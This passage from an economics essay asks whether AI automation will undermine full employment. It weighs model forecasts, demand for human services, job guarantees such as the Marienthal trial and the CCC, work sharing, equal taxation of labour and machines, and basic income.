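The exponents a, b and c add up to one, and AI counts as labour. Suppose c, the exponent on land, is 0.1, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed. Output then rises about 500-fold and the wage falls by half. Technology would need only to double to restore the wage, so scarce land seems a slow threat as long as technology keeps improving. Barnett's pessimism is mostly about the distant future, when he expects technology to approach physical limits.

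Korinek and Suh find a faster effect. When they give a fixed resource 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years people are no scarcer than machines. This version of their model includes no technical progress besides automation. In another version, where AI speeds up research, wages eventually rise without limit. They do not combine the two versions, so their results do not show which effect is stronger.

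### Would people pay for a human?

Some customers may want a person even when a machine is as good. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, gives the "relational sector", where the human relationship is part of what the customer buys, as the first candidate for what will stay scarce. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) notes that customers already pay extra for human work in craft, professional and luxury markets. It proposes reliable ways to prove that a person did the work, since the extra payment depends on customers believing it.

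Demand for services that customers want from a person could make growth create jobs again. In the earlier $10 trillion economy, 100 million workers earned $6 trillion. If machines take over everything except these services, and customers spend 10% of their income on them, total wages fall to $1 trillion. If output then grows to $60 trillion and the 10% share stays the same, total wages return to $6 trillion, enough for 100 million jobs at the old pay. This would take about 11 years at 18% annual growth, or about 60 years at 3%.

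We lack good evidence on the size of this share. Current spending on health care, education or restaurants is a poor guide because customers there mostly cannot choose an equally good machine. Thompson and colleagues point to strong evidence that people spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether they would want people or machines to provide those services. Domestic service is the nearest large precedent. By Marx's count, servants made up about 15% of working people in England and Wales in 1861, but their employers had no washing machines to use instead, so the figure doesn't show how many would have chosen a person over a machine.

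Restrepo doubts that people would keep this preference if machines did the work much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for a wedding, a football match or a visit to a lonely relative.

Society could also reserve some work for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. But in their simulation of a government that slows automation to raise wages as fast as possible, the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could.

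### What would have to be true, and when?

Growth would stop creating paid work only if machines could do all the work it requires, including kinds nobody has invented yet. There would also have to be enough machines that firms didn't need people to make up a shortage. And customers would have to spend a shrinking share of their growing incomes on services that only a person can provide. Even then, workers would lose their existing jobs only if machines also came to cost less than the lowest pay those workers would accept.

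The models are little help in predicting when this might happen. Korinek and Suh took their 5-year and 20-year scenarios from a range that Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. Counting from then, wages in the aggressive 5-year scenario would have collapsed around 2026, and no such collapse occurred. The 20-year scenario remains possible, since wages rise in its early years.

Restrepo gives no date for the long-run limit he describes, but his figures allow a rough estimate. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Capacity would have to grow 80,000-fold to 8 million-fold to match eight billion brains, at which point computers would earn half of all income in his model. That growth would take 16 to 23 years if capacity doubled every year. But AI may not need as much computation as a brain. Epoch AI's count of tens of millions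 of agents suggests that it can do useful work with much less.

Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an "extreme change" scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Once growth in Korinek and Suh's model economy reached 18% a year, its GDP would rise by that much in less than two years.

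Much of the disagreement about timing is about how fast costs will fall. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that, for tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If a machine costs 1,000 times as much as a person, halving its cost every year closes the gap in ten years. At the 13-fold yearly decline that Epoch AI measured, it takes less than three. But Epoch AI measured the cost of running AI models on test questions, and firms also have to pay for robots, fitting the technology to each workplace and checking the results.

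## Should full employment remain the goal?

If growth stopped creating enough jobs, a government could still promise work to everyone who wanted it and look for another way to provide it. It could also decide that people no longer needed jobs as much as they once did. The choice depends partly on why governments adopted the goal of full employment.

### Where the goal came from

In Britain, about 10% or more of insured workers were unemployed in nearly every year between 1921 and 1939. American unemployment was still almost 15% in 1940, then fell to about 1% by 1944 as the government bought weapons and drafted soldiers. The war convinced many voters that governments could end mass unemployment. Many also feared that it would return when the troops came home.

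William Beveridge, the economist behind much of Britain's post-war welfare state, gave full employment a demanding definition in 1944: "always more vacant jobs than unemployed men", as quoted in *The Beveridge Plan* by the campaign group NJFAC, at fair wages and in places where unemployed people could take them. He did not expect to end all unemployment. In *Maintenance Of Employment*, part of his 1942 report on social insurance, he aimed to make it rare for anyone to be out of work for more than 26 weeks at a stretch.

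Beveridge would not have accepted a monthly payment as a substitute for a job, because his reasons for wanting full employment went beyond lost output and lost pay. Whiteside (2021) quotes his view that "idleness even on an income corrupts; the feeling of not being wanted demoralizes".

The US Congress was more cautious. An early draft of the Employment Act of 1946 declared that Americans able to work and seeking work had a right to a full-time job, and committed the federal government to spending enough to make that possible. Congress removed both provisions and promised only to promote "maximum employment, production, and purchasing power". In 1978 it set a target of 4% unemployment within five years, but the rate averaged 9.6% in 1983.

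Maximum employment is also one of the goals in the Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026), alongside stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Congress gave the Fed this mandate in 1977. The Fed sets no numerical target for employment, and in practice aims for the highest level it can sustain while keeping prices stable. Its economist Fernando Martin discusses the choice not to set a numerical target in the St. Louis Fed's *How Does the Fed Interpret and Pursue the Dual Mandate?*

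If machines made many people not worth hiring, the Fed could still meet its mandate, but Beveridge would have counted this as a failure because his definition of full employment requires jobs that unemployed people can do. By his measure, the United States was on the borderline of full employment in mid-2026, with about as many vacancies as unemployed people.

### Would employers accept it?

By the early 1940s most economists agreed that government spending could produce full employment. In *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), the Polish economist Michał Kalecki predicted that business leaders would resist full employment even though it would raise their profits.

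He gave three reasons. First, a government that relies on private investment to create jobs has to keep business confident, which gives business a hold over policy that it would lose if the government could create jobs itself. Second, business leaders dislike what the government would spend money on. Public investment might spread into industries they want for themselves, and subsidies for ordinary people's consumption offend the principle that people should earn their bread. His third and best-known reason is that under lasting full employment, "the sack" stops frightening workers because they can soon find another job.

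Kalecki expected governments to end slumps by spending more, then to cut back soon after reaching full employment under pressure from business and from people living on interest. He called this a "political business cycle" and thought the United States had already been through one. Its government cut the budget deficit sharply in 1937, and the recovery collapsed.

History supports Kalecki only in part. Unemployment in much of western Europe stayed very low for most of the 1950s and 1960s, and employers did not end it. Central banks did accept high unemployment in the 1980s, but their stated reason was inflation. That reason is hard to separate from Kalecki's explanation, because workers who do not fear being fired can push up wages, and firms then raise prices. Automation also gives employers another way to respond to confident workers, since a firm that can install a machine has less need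 of unemployed people who could replace them.

### Should the government create the jobs itself?

Sperling, who ran the White House's National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, wants full employment to be the explicit goal of AI policy. One of his arguments is Kalecki's third reason seen from the worker's side. When employers are short of staff, workers can demand a share of what the machines produce, which they can't do if they live on government payments. He also argues that there is plenty of useful work to pay for, particularly in care and in helping people who need a second chance.

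A job guarantee is the most direct way to pursue full employment. The government offers a job at a fixed wage to anyone who wants one, so the scheme grows when private employers cut back and shrinks when they hire. Because it doesn't depend on firms finding people cheaper than machines, it could work even in a "jobless boom", when ordinary stimulus fails to restore employment.

Such proposals returned to American politics in 2026. Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee, with locally run jobs paying at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Representative Greg Casar called for a mass employment programme funded by taxing AI in The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026).

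The best evidence from a rich country comes from a trial in Gramatneusiedl, Austria. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped design the trial and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). The municipality includes Marienthal, where the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the effects of mass unemployment in the early 1930s, after the town's one large factory closed.

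Participants had about eight weeks of training. Some then took jobs with ordinary employers, usually with a wage subsidy. Most joined a new social enterprise, where they looked after children, did carpentry, kept up public gardens and helped elderly neighbours. They could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but nobody did.

Kasy and Lehner randomly divided the first 62 people into two groups, one of which started four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the first group had reached the job stage, its members had an average income of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 in the second group. They also felt more secure, more active and more valued by other people. Their physical health and attitudes to risk had not clearly changed, which is reassuring because a job is unlikely to change either in a few months.

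Over three and a half years, participants were employed for an average of 771 days, compared with 216 for similar people in nearby towns. Subsidised jobs accounted for 518 of the 555 extra days. Long-term unemployment almost disappeared among those eligible, and short-term unemployment did not rise, so the guaranteed jobs do not seem to have put other people out of work.

The scheme raised public spending per eligible person by only 28%, from €850 to €1,092 a month. The increase was this small because Austria would otherwise have paid these people about €720 a month in benefits. In most American states, unemployment benefits normally end after 26 weeks or less, so a guarantee there would replace far less existing spending.

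The trial was also small. Its first participants made up about 1.5% of the local labour force, and finding useful work for 62 people is much easier than finding it for a tenth of a country. Kasy and Lehner cite research on a reform of India's rural job guarantee, a much larger scheme. That research found large benefits for the wider economy and no loss of private jobs. But evidence from poor farming districts is a doubtful guide to how a job guarantee would work for accountants who lose their jobs.

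### What the New Deal's young workers gained

Sperling's main historical example is the Civilian Conservation Corps (CCC), which employed about three million young American men between 1933 and 1942. They lived in camps, planted forests and built national parks. President Roosevelt's aides told him that sending the unemployed money would be cheaper. He replied that the government had to preserve unemployed people's self-respect as well as keep them from destitution.

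Aizer, Early and colleagues, in *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal’s Youth Employment Program*, traced roughly 25,000 participants in Colorado and New Mexico through census, military, pension and death records. They compared men who served for longer with men who served for less time, since many left for arbitrary reasons such as the closure of a camp. A year of service went with 5.2% higher lifetime earnings and about one more year of life. (Sperling's figure of 4.6% matches an earlier version of the research, which NBER's *Long-Term Benefits of Experience in a Youth Employment Program* (2020) summarises. It refers to just under ten months of service.)

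Men who served in the Civilian Conservation Corps (CCC) were no more likely to have a job soon afterwards, and their wages were no higher. Anyone evaluating the programme after only a few years would have judged it a failure. To check for bias, Aizer and colleagues used a 1990s randomised trial of Job Corps, a youth training programme modelled on the CCC, and their estimates barely changed.

This is good evidence that public employment can have lasting benefits for poor young men. It is weaker evidence for the value of work itself, because the camps also provided food, medical care and schooling to people who were often undernourished. With these extras, the government spent about $1,004 a year on each man, nearly three times his pay.

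A modern job guarantee would face a wage problem that the CCC did not. At $25 an hour, or $52,000 a year for full-time work, guaranteed jobs would pay more than the $23.80 an hour that the median American worker earned in May 2024. Millions of people might leave private jobs for public ones unless their employers raised pay. Supporters would welcome the raises, but the government could also end up employing a large part of the workforce. The Marienthal jobs avoided this problem by paying less than half the average local wage.

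The other problem with a job guarantee, which gets worse as machines improve, is that the government would be paying people just to show up if a machine could do the same job far more cheaply. Kalecki, who strongly supported full employment, warned against public works that nobody needs and preferred to subsidise ordinary people's consumption once the useful projects ran out. A job guarantee is therefore most attractive while there is still valuable work that private employers won't pay for.

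### Could people share the remaining work?

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes forecast that living standards would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years. He expected people would then share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He was about right on living standards, but the average employee of a private American firm still works 34.4 hours a week, because people have used most of the gains to buy more rather than to work less.

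If output per hour grew one percentage point faster than output, the working week would have to shrink by 1% a year to keep the number of jobs steady. At that rate, Americans would take about 83 years to reach the fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted.

The problem is the hourly cost of labour. Suppose a factory needs 4,000 hours of labour a week and, besides pay, spends $150 a week per employee on insurance, training and other expenses.

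| | 40-hour week | 35 hours, pay cut in proportion | 35 hours, same weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly pay | $1,000 | $875 | $1,000 |
| Employer's cost per hour | $28.75 | $29.29 | $32.86 |
| People needed for 4,000 hours | 100 | 114 | 114 |

The 14 extra jobs appear only if the factory still buys 4,000 hours of labor at the higher cost. In an earlier example, a firm kept a shirt inspector on $30 an hour because the inspector cost 50 cents a shirt and a camera cost 55 cents. If the inspector's week fell from 40 hours to 35 at the same weekly pay, the cost would rise to 57 cents a shirt, and the firm would buy the camera.

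Something like this may have happened in France. In 1982 the government cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39, and most workers' monthly pay stayed the same. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz (2002), in *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39*, compared people who had been working 40 hours with people already working slightly less. They estimated that 2 to 4% of the affected workers lost their jobs because of the change, with the worst losses among minimum-wage workers.

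France went further around 2000 by introducing a 35-hour week. Government statisticians credited the policy with about 350,000 new jobs, but the same laws cut payroll taxes, which encourages hiring by itself. Matthieu Chemin and Étienne Wasmer (2009) compared the rest of France with Alsace-Moselle, which has two extra public holidays and where firms shortened the working week by less. If shorter hours created jobs, employment should have grown more slowly in Alsace-Moselle. They found no significant difference in employment growth.

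In West Germany, the metalworkers' union won a series of cuts in weekly hours starting in 1985, and other unions followed. Jennifer Hunt's *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (1999) found that hourly wages rose enough to make up for the lost hours, but that employment did not clearly rise and may have fallen.

Germany has had more success with temporary cuts in working hours. Volkswagen shortened its working week by a fifth in 1994, with lower pay, to avoid about 30,000 redundancies. In 2009 German output fell by more than 5%, but unemployment hardly rose, partly because firms shortened hours and the government replaced some of the lost pay. Firms had good reason to keep those workers because they expected orders to recover. Tasks taken over by machines will not come back, so the same scheme could keep people for years in jobs that are disappearing.

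Sharing work has therefore saved existing jobs in slumps more reliably than it has created new ones. Work sharing should be easier when hourly pay is growing. If productivity and hourly pay both rise by 4%, people can work 4% less for the same weekly income, and each product costs no more to make. But when automation reduces labour's share of income, hourly pay rises more slowly than productivity, so workers who cut their hours in line with productivity lose some weekly income. They may still want the extra leisure, and shorter hours can be worthwhile even if they create no jobs.

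### Can governments steer technology?

Acemoglu and Johnson would rather change what machines do, by developing more tools that let people take on new tasks. They want governments to fund research into such tools, especially for education and health care, and to give workers a voice in how AI develops. They also propose a tax on digital advertising, to make room for business models that do not depend on capturing attention and collecting data.

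The simplest proposal from supporters of full employment is to tax labour and machines at the same rate. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimate that the United States taxes labour at 25% or more but equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose a worker takes home $24 an hour and a machine does the same work for $26 before tax. With a 25% tax on pay and a 5% tax on the machine, the worker costs $30 and the machine $27.30, so the firm buys the machine. If both taxes were 15%, the worker would cost $27.60 and the machine $29.90, so the firm would hire the worker.

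The worker would keep the task, and society would stop paying for a machine that costs more than the person it replaces. In their model, an ideal tax system would raise employment by about 4%. It would do nothing against a machine that cost $12 an hour. (A special tax on automation, which other economists propose for a different reason, could make up a larger difference but would waste the savings.)

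Inventors respond to prices. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that carmakers facing higher fuel prices, including fuel taxes, filed more patents for clean engines and fewer for dirty ones. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that machinery makers develop more automation when low-skilled workers in their markets cost more. So governments can probably influence the direction of technology to some extent.

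Choosing the right direction for technology is harder because nobody can measure in advance how many jobs a piece of software will replace, as they can measure the carbon from an engine. A school could use the same AI tutor to give each pupil more of a teacher's attention or to employ fewer teachers. Even with a century of patents to study, Autor and colleagues could only roughly separate technologies that automate work from those that augment it. A tax office would have to do this for products that did not exist yet. Businesses in a country that blocked a useful technology might also lose customers to competitors in a country that allowed it.

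Governments have the most control over the direction of technology when they are the customer. A public health service can buy diagnostic software and use it to give nurses more responsibility, if taxpayers will pay for the nurses. Other ways of steering technology take a long time. Autor and colleagues used inventions from two decades earlier to predict changes in employment, so research that begins now may come too late for people whose jobs are at risk in the next few years. And if machines could do every new task as soon as it was invented, redirecting innovation would no longer create work for people.

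Equal taxes on labour and machines seem worthwhile in any case, because they remove a distortion. The rest of the programme is a reasonable bet on new tasks, but it is too slow and uncertain to be the only plan for full employment.

### Should income depend on having a job?

All three answers assume that people should get most of their income from work. Some philosophers questioned this long before modern AI. Hannah Arendt, in *The Human Condition* (1958), feared that automation would produce "a society of laborers without labor". She thought modern societies had organised themselves almost entirely around labour and had forgotten the other activities, such as politics, that would make freedom from labour worth having. She did not propose a basic income.

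In *Critique of Economic Reason* (1988), the French philosopher André Gorz objected to replacing lost industrial jobs with personal services. Suppose a lawyer who earns $200 an hour pays a cleaner $15 an hour for housework that would take either of them two hours. This saves no time overall, and the job exists only because the lawyer earns so much more per hour than the cleaner. Gorz wanted everyone to work less without losing income, and in the 1990s he came to support an unconditional basic income.

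His objection is a problem for anyone who expects services to absorb displaced workers. It is weaker against Sperling's plans for care work, because trained carers can do things that families cannot, and caring for someone with dementia leaves relatives little time for anything else.

The *Triple Revolution* memorandum asked for a guaranteed income in 1964. Sperling, who opposes the current plans, describes several kinds. A universal basic income would pay everyone the same amount in cash. An "AI dividend" would come from a public fund that owned shares in AI companies, much as Alaska pays its residents from a fund built on oil money. "Universal basic capital" would give people the shares themselves.

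The case for these plans gets stronger as machines become more capable. A government can pay people quickly without inventing work for them or judging who deserves help, and the payments become easier to afford as automation raises output. Made-up jobs also become more wasteful as machines get cheaper.

The cost depends heavily on how many people are out of work. The table compares a payment of $1,000 a month to all 276 million Americans aged 16 and over with full-time jobs at $25 an hour for everyone who is unemployed.

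| Unemployment rate | Wages for guaranteed jobs | Basic income |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% (October 2026) | $0.4 trillion a year | $3.3 trillion a year |
| 20% | $1.8 trillion a year | $3.3 trillion a year |
| 40% | $3.6 trillion a year | $3.3 trillion a year |

The jobs pay more than four times as much per person as the basic income, but cost less in total until well over a third of the labour force needs one. These figures leave out the cost of supervisors and equipment, and of people who would join the scheme from other jobs or from outside the labour force. They also overstate the cost of a basic income, since a government could take the money back from well-paid people through taxes. Even so, they support Sperling's argument that equal payments to everyone could crowd out spending on jobs while most people still have work.

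A dividend from AI shares would be small at first. A fund with $1 trillion in shares that paid out 4% a year would give each person about $145. To pay $12,000 a year, it would need about $83 trillion, more than two and a half times the country's annual output.

In the largest American trial of a basic income, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) studied 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years, and compared them with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced the share in work by about two percentage points and the average working week by a little over an hour. The effect was modest, but people who know that the money will stop after three years have good reason to keep their jobs.

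A more serious worry is that people without jobs would depend on whoever pays them. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes the Gulf states, where governments have long given most working citizens comfortable public jobs. These employees were happier than those in private firms. But after oil prices fell in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies and often repressed people who protested. People who live on a dividend can't strike, as workers whose labour an economy needs can, so they can only vote, if they have that right.

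### Is it the job or the money?

Sperling's first objection to a basic income is that a payment cannot replace the dignity and purpose people get from work. This is hard to test because people who lose a job usually lose its income too. The Marienthal trial doesn't separate the effects of work from those of income, since participants gained a job and €392 a month at the same time.

One experiment did separate the effects of work from those of income. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, studied 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. One group received a weekly payment, and another received the same amount for doing simple survey work. The work improved their well-being far more than the money alone, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. But these refugees had very little else to do, and a job would probably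 add less to the life of someone who already has hobbies, friends and family to fill their time.

Evidence from richer countries is mixed. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed German men over several years and found that lost income explained only a small part of the unhappiness that came with unemployment. Chan and colleagues cite an Australian study in which financial strain was the best predictor of how unemployed people felt, followed by benefits of work that Jahoda identified, such as status, a structured day and a shared purpose. Both findings could be right, since German unemployment benefits were relatively generous.

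Benefits do not remove all the harm of losing a job. In Denmark, which has a strong welfare state, people who lost their jobs when a plant closed were 79% more likely to die in that year than they otherwise would have been, and 11% more likely twenty years later. Comparing countries suggests money matters too. Depression rose almost four times as much after plant closures in the United States as in Europe, although different attitudes to work may explain part of the gap.

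Much of what people miss without a job seems to be social standing. When unemployed people in a German study reached retirement age, their income and daily routine hardly changed but they became more satisfied with life, apparently because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. Choice also matters. About 70% of retirees feel much the same after they stop working as before, but those forced to retire tend to do worse.

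Most people go on working when given the choice. Between 85% and 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept a job, though many used the money to work less or take unpaid leave. People may not need much paid work to benefit from it. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) followed about 70,000 British adults and found that moving from no paid work to eight hours a week or less was linked to better mental health, with no clear further gain from longer hours. People who can find a job may be healthier to begin with, so the effect could be smaller than it appears.

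Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would fall well short of replacing work, but they left trials of basic income out of their review. Vivalt's trial fits Chan and colleagues' conclusion, since the improvement in recipients' mental health faded after the first year. But the conclusion is too strong as a general claim, because everyone in that trial lived in a society where most adults had jobs.

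A British study found that unemployment hurts people less when their partner or many of their neighbours are also out of work. Someone who loses a job to AI when unemployment is around 4% gets little of that protection, and will usually want another job as well as an income. Even a few hours of work a week might help. If half of all adults had no job, much of the shame might disappear, and a good income with plenty to do could be enough for many of them. The case for full employment is therefore strongest while most people still work.
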